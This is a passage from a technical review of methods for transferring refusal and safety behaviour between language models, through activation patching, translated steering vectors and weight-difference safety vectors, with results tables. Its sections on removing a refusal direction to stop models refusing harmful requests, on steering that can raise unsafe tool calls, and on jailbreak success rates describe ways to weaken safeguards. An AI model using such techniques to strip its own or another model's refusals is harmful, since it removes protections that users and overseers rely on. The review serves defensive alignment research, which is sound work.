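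This division could suit alignment transfer, because a donor's caution might pass through the cache while the recipient keeps its own skills, which depend more on the weights it uses as it writes. But Loos and Eberle's refusing model had learned to refuse harmless requests indiscriminately, so they didn't test whether the cache can carry the judgement about which requests to refuse. Their results also come mostly from a light form of fine-tuning, and the cache mattered less in models they tuned more heavily.

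### Which directions survive post-training?

A direction taken from one version of a model doesn't always work in another. Du and colleagues compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in base models and their post-trained versions. They calculated both kinds of direction by subtracting averages, as Wang and colleagues did.

Truthfulness transferred easily from the base model to the Instruct model. Adding or subtracting the truthfulness direction can make a model label a false statement as true, or a true one as false. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own. Across six sets of statements, their effects differed by no more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

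Refusal was harder. The researchers added the refusal direction to make models refuse harmless requests, and removed it from the activations to stop the models refusing harmful ones. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Intervention | None | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
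| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

The base model's direction had little effect on the Llama and Gemma models. It worked better on the small Qwen model, especially for stopping refusals. Post-training seems to change how a model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth.

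Alignment transfer usually needs the opposite direction, from the post-trained model to the base model, where the evidence is more encouraging. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reports that a vector from a chat model can make its base version refuse. The base models already refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat models, so the vector may strengthen an existing tendency. The pattern was different in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT and so contains none of its refusals.

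A donor's direction can also make a fine-tuned version of the donor safer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction from Llama 2's chat version and built it into the weights of a medical version of that model. The success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, fell by 87%. Fine-tuning can move refusal to a different layer, so the researchers used the original model's direction at the layer where they had found refusal in the medical version.

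Patching that works in one direction between two models may fail in the other, and results for refusal aren't a guide to other behaviours. When Du and colleagues copied activations that carried factual knowledge, transfer from base to post-trained models almost always worked, but the reverse often failed.

### What does a successful patch prove?

A successful patch proves that the copied activations were enough to produce the behaviour in that recipient on those prompts, but not that the donor needs them. To test that, researchers replace the same activations in the donor and see whether the behaviour disappears. Loos and Eberle ran both tests on a Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained to reason step by step even when told not to. Copying its cache into the untuned model was enough to transfer this behaviour, but the trained model still reasoned step by step without its own cache.

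A patch also does not show where the behaviour originated. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that patching identifies where information starts to affect the output. An activation at layer 20 contains the results of all the earlier layers, so any of them could have produced the information. Sharma and Trivedi found that layers 2 to 11 jointly produced refusal in Llama 2 7B, and that replacing up to four consecutive layers with the base model's never removed it.

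It can also be unclear whether the donor supplied something new or activated something the recipient already had. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* found that fine-tuning improved a mechanism the base model already had for tracking which object is in which box. Sharma and Trivedi studied models trained to forget dangerous biology. Copying activations from the original model restored correct answers, but those activations might have contained the answers themselves. A direction computed only from the model trained to forget also recovered part of the lost accuracy, so that model had kept some of the knowledge.

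Finally, a patch can work even when researchers don't understand how. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) first copied the activation patterns that its theory suggested were important from a fine-tuned model to its base version, which raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. It then copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, and this recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Safety neurons are similarly hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top safety neurons promote, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

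## Can a safety direction found in one model be translated for another?

InferAligner adds a donor's steering vector to the recipient unchanged, which works because the two models are closely related and the same size. Other pairs need a map that converts the donor's activations into the recipient's before the vector can be added. Fitting such a map takes little data, sometimes only 100 prompts. In tests so far, a translated vector has made a large model much safer when the donor was a smaller model from the same family. The evidence for transfer between families is weaker.

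### Why does a direction need translating?

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and the 70-billion-parameter version with 8,192, so a vector from one can't be added to an activation in the other.

Even with equal lengths, the hundredth number in one model would have no particular relation to the hundredth number in another, because each model's training starts from different random weights. The scale can differ too. In the Llama and Gemma models that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares, the average variance of these numbers among texts of the same kind is about 0.01 for Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma. The standard deviation of a typical number is therefore several hundred times as large in Gemma.

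Models also differ in depth. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80, so a direction from layer 20 of one has no obvious matching layer in the other.

### How does a linear map translate a direction?

The usual solution is to run both models on the same prompts and learn how their activations correspond. For each prompt i, a program records the donor's activation xᵢ and the recipient's activation yᵢ. It then finds the matrix W and the offset b that minimise the total squared error,

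Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (W xᵢ + b)‖².

This is ordinary least-squares regression. W has one row for each number in the recipient's activation and one column for each number in the donor's, so the two activations can have different lengths.

A safety direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

(W x₁ + b) − (W x₂ + b) = W(x₁ − x₂).

If d is the donor's direction, the translated direction is therefore Wd.

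Suppose each model's activations had only two numbers, and both models read three harmless prompts.

| Prompt | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| A poem | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| A bus timetable | (2, 1) | (−1, 4) |

One map fits all three prompts exactly. The recipient's first number is the negative of the donor's second, and its second number is twice the donor's first. If the donor's safety direction is (0, 3), the translated direction is (−3, 0). Adding (0, 3) untranslated would change the recipient's second number, which corresponds to the donor's first and is unrelated to safety.

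The map can translate the safety direction even though none of the prompts concerned safety, because the prompts varied along both of the donor's dimensions. If the donor's second number had been 0 for every prompt, the regression would have had no data on how to map it, and the safety direction would have been lost. This is a serious risk with real models, because a hundred prompts can determine a map along at most 100 directions, out of several thousand. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), which tests linear maps between the input vectors of different language models, finds that the maps connect models within the subspaces used for training but not outside them.

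### Can the vocabulary supply the map?

Earlier work fitted the map to the models' vocabularies instead of their responses to prompts. A language model stores an output vector, or unembedding, for every token. The token's logit is the dot product of this vector and the model's final activation. Two models with the same tokenizer have output vectors for the same tokens, which gives the regression a large set of matching pairs.

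Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, used this idea to make models less toxic. They trained a matrix that adjusts GPT-2 Large's output vectors, then converted it for other models using a linear map between the vocabularies. To test each model, they generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 prompts, scored the most toxic continuation of each prompt from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.527 originally and 0.307 with the converted matrix, close to the 0.296 it scored with its own matrix. The gap was larger for the medium-sized model, which scored 0.308 with the converted matrix and 0.215 with its own.

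*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to steering vectors from the middle layers. It fitted a map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applied that map to the steering vectors. This can work because each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector, so an early change can persist to the final layer, where it raises the logits of related tokens.

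Vectors translated from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion one had similar effects to the larger model's own vectors in most cases. They covered seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. But the tests were multiple-choice questions, and in one example the "refusal" option was to decline to say whether God exists, which is quite different from refusing to help with a crime.

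The method also depends on the two vocabularies having similar geometry. Lee and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of tokens in each model and found that these similarities usually matched closely between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. They matched poorly between Gemma 2 models, so even models from one developer with a shared tokenizer may be unsuitable. Fitting the map to activations does not require a shared tokenizer.

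### Why can a general donor spoil a specialist's answers?

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (August 2026) introduces CREST, which fits a map to activations so that a general-purpose donor model can make a specialised model safer. A fault in methods such as BlendIn, which combine word predictions, motivated CREST.

A model ends its answer by generating a special stop token. A specialist has learned to generate it when a task in its field is finished, but a general donor may predict more text at that point. Blending the two predictions can lower the stop token's probability enough for the answer to continue. The table shows the results of using BlendIn to guide Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, on school arithmetic problems.

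| Donor | Answers that continued past a stop token | Correct answer present but not last | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same family) | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With Qwen3 as the donor, 84.8% of the wrong answers contained the correct number. The scoring program took the last number in the text, so part of the collapse comes from the scoring rule. A person might have found the right answer before the extra text, but software that reads answers automatically would have the same problem as the scoring program. An operator also can't predict the loss of accuracy from how often a donor overrides the stop token, since Llama and Gemma did so as often as Qwen3 but lowered accuracy by only about three points.

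### How does CREST work?

The setup uses 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts suited to the specialist's field. A program finds the donor layer where the average activations for the two groups are farthest apart, usually one of the last layers. It pairs this layer with the recipient layer at the same relative depth and fits W. It also uses the recipient's own partial answers to compute a detection vector v, which points from the unsafe average to the safe one.

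Each new request then goes through five steps:

1. The recipient writes a short probe, which is the first 15 tokens of its answer in coding and mathematics and a single token in medicine.
2. The program takes the recipient's last-layer activation h at the end of the probe and computes a threat score, s = (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2. The score is 0 if h points the same way as v and 1 if it points the opposite way.
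3. If s is below a threshold τ, halfway between the average scores for safe and unsafe prompts, the recipient finishes its answer alone.
4. Otherwise, the donor reads the request with a safe opening phrase in front of it, and separately reads the probe. The program subtracts the second activation from the first, scales the difference to length 1 and translates it with W.
5. The program adds the result to the recipient's activations for 50 tokens, after which the recipient continues alone.

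The steering strength is

α = α_max / (1 + exp(−10(s − τ))).

It starts at half the maximum when a request's score reaches the threshold, and rises to 73% of the maximum when the score is 0.1 higher.

Because the threat score doesn't depend on the recipient's uncertainty, CREST can catch harmful answers that the recipient writes confidently, which nudging would miss. CREST changes the recipient's activations, and this changes the logits computed from them, including the stop token's. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that CREST cannot suppress the stop token because it never edits token probabilities. The effect is limited, though, because steering lasts for only 50 tokens and never begins on requests that score as safe.

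### How much safer did CREST make the specialists?

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the donor for three specialists from other model families. For nudging and BlendIn, they used donors from the specialists' own families to limit the stop-token problem.

| Specialist and test | Alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: share of insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
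| Mathematics: suitable responses on XSTest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Medicine: refusals of unsafe medical requests | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The medical model had almost no room to improve. In coding, the gain was about 14 fewer insecure answers out of 351, and it depended on the settings. A probe of 5 or 25 tokens gave an insecure rate of 0.16, and steering three layers instead of one gave 0.17. The choice of donor also mattered. With Gemma 2 9B, the mathematics model scored 0.91, slightly worse than with no steering.

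Steering barely changed the specialists' skills. The largest change was a gain of one percentage point in coding, about one problem out of 114. The coding model solved only 23% of these problems without steering, so the test could have missed some damage. Stronger steering cut the insecure rate to 0.10 but lowered the coding score by three points. CREST took about 1.3 times as long as the recipient alone, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7 times for nudging.

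The medical result also shows how sensitive automatic judges can be to small changes in an answer. When the researchers removed the first few tokens of each answer before judging it, CREST's score fell from 0.99 to 0.96. In 17 of the 24 answers that now seemed less safe than the unsteered model's, the removed tokens contained the refusal. This drop is about as large as most of the differences between methods.

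The researchers did not test adversarial prompts, which they treat as separate from the safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning. They also did not compare the translated direction with a random one. CREST's direction is the difference between a request and a partial answer, so it includes differences in content and format as well as safety. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from safety information in the donor model.

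### Can a small model's direction make a larger one safer?

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, October 2026) did include random directions. The study examines tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. A model can refuse a request in words and still issue the command that carries it out. In one scenario, a user asks a recruitment assistant to exclude applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. The researchers counted a call as unsafe if it was valid, would have had real consequences and advanced the harmful request, even if the model also refused in words. They recorded the calls without executing them.

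To find the direction, they had a small model answer each harmful request four times. Let z be the share of its answers that contained an unsafe call, z̄ the average of z over all requests, and A the activation just before the answer began. The direction is the average of

(z − z̄) A,

scaled to length 1. Requests that produced more unsafe calls than average count positively and the others negatively, so subtracting the direction should make unsafe calls rarer.

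The researchers then fitted a map to a larger model from the same family using 1,024 harmless prompts. They first reduced each model's activations to the 256 directions with the most variance, which makes the regression more stable. The table shows the results when the system prompt gave no safety instructions.

| Donor and recipient | Unsafe calls without steering | Unsafe calls with steering | Change in accuracy on ordinary tool use |
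|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | None |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 1.0% | No usable setting | Not applicable |

Unsafe calls fell by about 35 percentage points for Llama and 8 for Ministral. The researchers found no suitable strength for Qwen because it made no relevant calls in the 340 responses they used to choose one. The Llama estimate is imprecise because the 800 responses in each condition came from only 40 scenarios, and its adjusted confidence interval runs from about 20 to 50 points.

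The same direction can also make unsafe calls more likely, so the technique can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

A system prompt telling the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests worked better than steering for both larger recipients. With the prompt and no steering, the rate of unsafe calls was 4.4% for Llama 70B and 0.75% for Ministral 14B. Steering may be more useful where prompts fail. The smaller Llama model still made unsafe calls in 53.9% of responses with this prompt, and subtracting its own direction cut the rate to 16.9%.

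Besides harmless prompts, the method needs the recipient's responses to harmful requests, which Bonás and colleagues used to choose the layer and the steering strength. An operator with those responses could instead calculate a direction in the recipient itself. For Llama 70B, a direction calculated this way cut unsafe calls by 29.9 points, slightly less than the translated direction did.

### What did the control directions show?

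Any strong enough change to the model's activations might disrupt unsafe calls, so a large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents safety. Bonás and colleagues therefore subtracted several other directions from Llama 70B's activations at the same layer and strength.

| Direction | Change in unsafe calls (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Three random directions | −1.0 to +0.8 |
| Direction used by a classifier to predict unsafe calls | −14.8 |
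| Direction calculated after shuffling the labels | −17.6 |
| Direction associated with making any tool call | −28.4 |
| Llama 70B's own direction for unsafe calls | −29.9 |
| Direction translated from Llama 8B | −35.2 |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the choice of direction matters. But a direction found with shuffled labels, which break the link between requests and behaviour, still had half the effect. Much of the reduction may therefore come from something less specific than a representation of harm. In Ministral 14B, the direction from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls by 6.8 points, so the effect of this control varies considerably between models.

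The result for "any tool call" suggests that subtracting the direction for unsafe calls may make a model less inclined to act on a harmful request without improving its judgement of harm. In the smaller models, this direction was nearly identical to the direction for making any call in response to such requests, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Llama 70B's accuracy on 914 legitimate tasks stayed the same, so the subtraction did not simply stop the model from using tools.

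The measured size of the effect also depends on which model judges the calls. The main judge was a DeepSeek model. When the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judge 952 of Llama 70B's responses, their labels differed on 58.9% of them. Steering cut unsafe calls from 53.6% to 15.0% according to Claude's labels, and from 18.3% to 5.9% according to Grok's. The relative reduction was still similar for all three judges, at 68% to 73%. No human checked the labels.

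### Which layers correspond?

CREST pairs layers by relative depth, which would match layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B with layer 65 of the 70-billion-parameter model. Bonás and colleagues instead chose each model's layer by how well a classifier could predict unsafe calls there, and paired layer 26 with layer 78. Both assume that one donor layer corresponds to one recipient layer.

In October 2026, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested that assumption in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, using a method called MATCHA. For each prompt, MATCHA predicts every layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers. It learns the weights together with a conversion between the two models' coordinates. The conversion is a linear map followed by a small neural network, so it can also capture some nonlinear relationships.

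The researchers trained MATCHA on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 pairings of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a version that pairs layers by relative depth. In one test, they measured how often the translated activation was closer to the correct prompt's activation than to any other prompt's. In another, they took a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions in one model and applied it to activations translated from another model. They scored the probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

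| Direction of translation | Correct match, relative depth | Correct match, MATCHA | Probe AUC, relative depth | Probe AUC, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models of similar size | 72.7% | 83.3% | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 75.7% | 84.7% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 68.6% | 80.8% | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The learned weights mostly match layers by depth, early with early and late with late. But each layer draws on several neighbouring layers in the other model, and accuracy fell when Sudakov and colleagues restricted it to one, and also when they used the same weights for every prompt. MATCHA's advantage was largest between model families, where relative depth is less reliable for matching layers. Pairs that included Gemma generally gave worse results.

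Better matches did not always make the translation much more useful. The probe barely improved for translations from larger to smaller models. For models of similar size, the overlap between the sets of five most likely next tokens rose only from 0.447 to 0.455, where 1 is a complete match.

The Llama and Ministral results on tool calls also suggest that an accurate map isn't enough to predict a useful intervention. Ministral's map predicted activations on new harmless prompts much better than Llama's (normalised error of 0.25 versus 0.60), and the reduction to 256 directions kept more of Ministral's safety direction. But steering had a much larger effect on Llama, which had more unsafe behaviour to correct.

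### Do models share representations?

A safety direction should be easier to translate if separately trained models represent the world in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models become more capable, they converge towards a shared representation, even when their architectures and training data differ.

Models' representations may converge less than earlier work suggested. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity measures give higher scores to deeper or wider models. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Different models still placed the same items close together, but at different distances.

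Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the highest score across many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a stronger similarity, in which language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles. This result concerns vectors derived from the models' Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) and may not apply to ordinary activations.

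Steering can work with less similarity between two models than the hypothesis implies. A least-squares map can stretch some directions and discard others, as long as it sends the safety direction to one that is useful for steering the second model. A successful transfer therefore doesn't prove that the two models have the same overall geometry.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests more directly what models share by translating both probes and steering directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted to neutral text. To use a donor's probe on a recipient, it converts the recipient's activation into the donor's coordinates and applies the probe there. Translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the recipient's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons,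 although nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the criteria set beforehand. Models from different families may therefore be more alike in the directions that detect a concept than in those that change related behaviour.

The largest safety improvement, in Llama 70B, came from a donor in the same family. Models in a family probably share much of their training data, so their similarity is weak evidence that independently trained models converge. CREST transfers a safety direction between families, but its gains are small enough that a comparison with random directions of equal strength is needed to show whether the donor's direction caused them.

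## Can alignment be added as a difference of weights?

Steering changes a model's activations every time it runs. An operator can instead change the model's weights once by adding the difference between the weights of two other versions of the model. The result is an ordinary model that runs without a donor.

### What is a task vector?

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as

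τ = θ(tuned) − θ(start),

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. Applying the vector to a model gives

θ(new) = θ + λτ.

The coefficient λ scales τ, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values on held-out data. Adding τ to the starting model with λ = 1 reproduces the tuned model. A negative λ moves the model away from the task.

In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model's weights cut the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments cut the share only to 1.8%.

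Task vectors can also be added together. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image models on eight tasks and added the vectors in pairs. The combined models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately tuned ones. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that addition depends on this. If two vectors share directions, adding one disturbs what the other has changed. The survey also warns that, because neural networks are nonlinear, two changes together can have effects that neither has alone.

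### How can a safety vector repair a fine-tuned model?

When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the repair is

θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γ [θ(aligned) − θ(unaligned)].

The part in brackets is the safety vector. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) justify the formula in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* by splitting the effect of fine-tuning into a useful change for the new task and an unwanted step of size μ backwards along the safety vector. After the repair, μ − γ of that step remains, so the repair is exact when γ = μ. Nobody knows μ in practice, so researchers choose γ by testing.

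The table shows a repair with three made-up weights and γ = 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unaligned copy | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Safety vector | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Repaired specialist | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The specialist keeps what it learned in the first weight, and the other two return to their aligned values. Real safety vectors also change weights that hold what the specialist learned. If the first entry of this one were −0.4, the repair would also remove 0.2 of the 0.6 the specialist gained in that weight.

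### How well did the first repairs work?

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA. To get an unaligned model, they trained a copy of Llama 2 7B chat to comply with harmful requests, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. This training should leave most of the copy's other abilities intact. They didn't subtract a base model because post-training also makes a model more helpful, so the difference between a chat model and its base version mixes helpfulness with safety.

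They then fine-tuned the chat model separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on mathematics. They used both full tuning, which updates every weight, and parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to three sets of harmful questions.

| | Parameter-efficient tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | 18.6% | 9.2% |
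| Harmful answers after the repair | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Relative loss in task scores | 2.41% | 0.47% |

The original chat model gave harmful answers about 1.5% of the time, so by this measure the repair fully restored the safety of the fully tuned models. Task performance fell by less than one percentage point on average.

The 5.1% figure includes an extra step, DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Without DARE, the rate was about 6.2%, and the task losses in the table are for that version. DARE did not help on these three sets after full tuning.

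The vector was made using English, and it also worked in other languages, but less completely. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, parameter-efficient tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 10.2% to an average of 53.6%, and the repair lowered it to 27.4%. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why must the models share an ancestor?

The formula adds weights entry by entry, so the models need the same architecture. They also normally need the same starting weights, because weights at the same position in two separately trained models can have different functions.

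Suppose a layer has two hidden units. Swapping them, along with all their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but rearranges its weights. A task vector made for the original model would then change the wrong units. Separate training produces much larger differences than one swap. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared image models of the same design trained on different data. The models represented similar relationships between images, but their activations for the same image pointed in almost unrelated directions.

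Models fine-tuned from the same weights don't have this problem, because each unit usually keeps roughly the same role. A safety vector from a chat model can therefore work in a specialist model that someone else trained from the same base model.

Several methods try to transfer task vectors between models that lack this common start. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the units so that an old vector fits a newly pretrained model. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) drops the vector's entries that conflict with the new model's gradient, which measures how small weight changes would affect its performance. Both methods still require the models to have the same architecture.

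Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, allow the models to have layers of different widths. Their method, THESEUS, runs both models on the same examples and fits two maps for each layer, T(in) for its inputs and T(out) for its outputs. The translated vector is

τ(recipient) = T(out) τ(donor) T(in)ᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. When the recipient is wider, the maps preserve lengths and angles, so the translated change is the same size as the original.

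On eight image tasks, a translated vector raised the recipient's average accuracy from 58.8% to 66.6%, about a quarter of the gain from direct fine-tuning, which raised it to 90.4%. Filling the missing entries with zeros did not improve accuracy, and maps without the restriction on lengths and angles lowered it by 6.5 points.

Son and colleagues improve on THESEUS by also using gradients. They fit one map to a layer's inputs and another to the gradients at its output, because each training step changes the layer's weights in proportion to the product of the two. This narrows the gap with direct fine-tuning.

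These results concern ordinary tasks such as image classification. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the transfer of safety vectors between different language models to future work. A quarter of the possible gain could be useful in a classifier, but a safety repair that weak would probably fail to prevent most harmful answers.

### Does trimming the safety vector help?

A safety vector contains billions of small changes, many of which may have little to do with safety. *Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) computes the vector in the opposite direction, as a harmful copy's weights minus the aligned model's. It keeps the largest 10% of the entries, sets the rest to zero, and subtracts the result from the recipient's weights.

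The method then adds a steering vector while the model runs. This vector is the main direction in which the recipient's activations differ between paired safe and unsafe answers to about 30 harmful questions. The method adds it at every layer and token, then rescales each activation to its original length. The vector comes from the recipient itself, so only adding the weight difference transfers anything from another model.

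The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer, according to GPT-4.

| Recipient | Unchanged | Weight step only | Activation step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 19.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 79.6% | 51.4% | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| LlamaMath (mathematics) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |
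| EvolCodeAlpaca (coding) | 92.2% | 62.1% | 88.1% | 51.5% |

Steering alone did little for the specialists, but it helped after the weight step. A steering vector computed from a model with weak refusals may contain little useful information about safety. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that specialists could not be steered well with their own directions.

Trimming mattered most for the two general chat models. Subtracting the full vector slightly raised their share of harmful answers, to 21.7% for Llama and 63.1% for Mistral. For two of the three specialist models, the full vector worked slightly better than the trimmed one.

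The combined method lowered WizardMath's score on school arithmetic only slightly, from 82.0% to 81.0%. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2 and rose slightly for Mistral, from 5.2% to 5.7%. But the coding model still answered half of the harmful requests.

### Can a cleaner vector and better scaling limit the damage?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, change both how they make the safety vector and how they add it. When they train the harmful copy, they replace the model with a linear approximation,

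f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ).

Here f is the model's output for input x, Δ is the change in weights, and ∇f shows how the output responds to small changes in each weight. In this approximation, the effects of two weight changes add up, which should make the safety vector interfere less with other tasks. The idea comes from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). It found that linear versions of image models were better at forgetting a task when its vector was subtracted, but less accurate when vectors were added. EnchTable uses the approximation only to make the vector, so the repaired model remains nonlinear.

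The method then scales the safety vector in two steps. It first sets the vector's overall size to a fraction β of the size of the specialist's own change from its pretrained weights, with β = 0.1 by default. It then calculates an interference score s for each layer, based on how much the main directions of the two changes overlap, and multiplies that layer's part of the safety vector by exp(−s). A layer with no overlap keeps its full part of the vector, and a layer with a score of 1 keeps 37% of it.

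Wu and colleagues tested three specialist models based on Llama 3 8B. The table below shows results for the version in which they edited only the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Each cell gives the share of unsafe answers, followed by the score on the specialist's own tasks.

| Specialist | Unrepaired | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80.2%, 67.4% | 2.0%, 61.6% | 1.9%, 64.4% |
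| Mathematics | 47.1%, 59.7% | 4.2%, 44.3% | 0.6%, 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3%, 73.7% | 23.3%, 61.7% | 0.2%, 73.8% |

Adding RESTA's safety vector made the medical model less safe and less accurate. EnchTable avoided both problems, although the coding score still fell three points. None of the study's eleven datasets measures over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing harmless requests.

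Tests on the coding model show that both changes are needed. In these tests, which edited the attention layers, the full method cut unsafe answers to 2.9%. Without scaling, the rate stayed at 80.6%, which suggests that the unscaled vector was too small to have an effect. With scaling but an ordinary safety vector, the rate was 63.7% and the coding score fell by about ten points.

The vector's strength, β, also has to fall within a narrow range. The model gave unsafe answers less often than Meta's own chat model only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14, and it became less safe again as β rose above about 0.12. An operator would therefore need to test the repaired model, even though the method requires no access to the specialist's training data.

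EnchTable also works with other model families, but it needs an aligned model and a new safety vector for each architecture. It cut unsafe answers from 32.4% to 5.4% for a Qwen2.5 coding model and from 64.8% to 15.0% for a Mistral model. RESTA barely changed the Mistral model's rate, leaving it at 64.5%.

### Is the useful part of the vector low-rank?

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the parts of the safety vector that damage other abilities. Within a layer, this vector is a matrix that changes the layer's output. A low-rank matrix can change the output in only a few directions, and they assume that safety needs only those few.

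To find them, the aligned model processes 128 harmful requests with its own refusals, while a program records each layer's outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, ranks the directions in which those outputs vary most. The program puts the top r directions into the columns of a matrix U and replaces the layer's safety vector δ with

δ′ = U Uᵀ δ.

This removes any change to the output outside the chosen directions. If δ changes an output by (3, 4) and U contains only the first axis, δ′ changes it by (3, 0). The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions. It chooses r separately for each layer, keeping more directions where the variation is more spread out.

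The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three tasks. Each cell gives the task score, then the refusal rate on AdvBench, measured with Llama Guard. The medical score is BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Unrepaired | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news articles | 86%, 4% | 69%, 51% | 85%, 100% |
| Classifying questions by topic | 63%, 4% | 25%, 33% | 64%, 100% |
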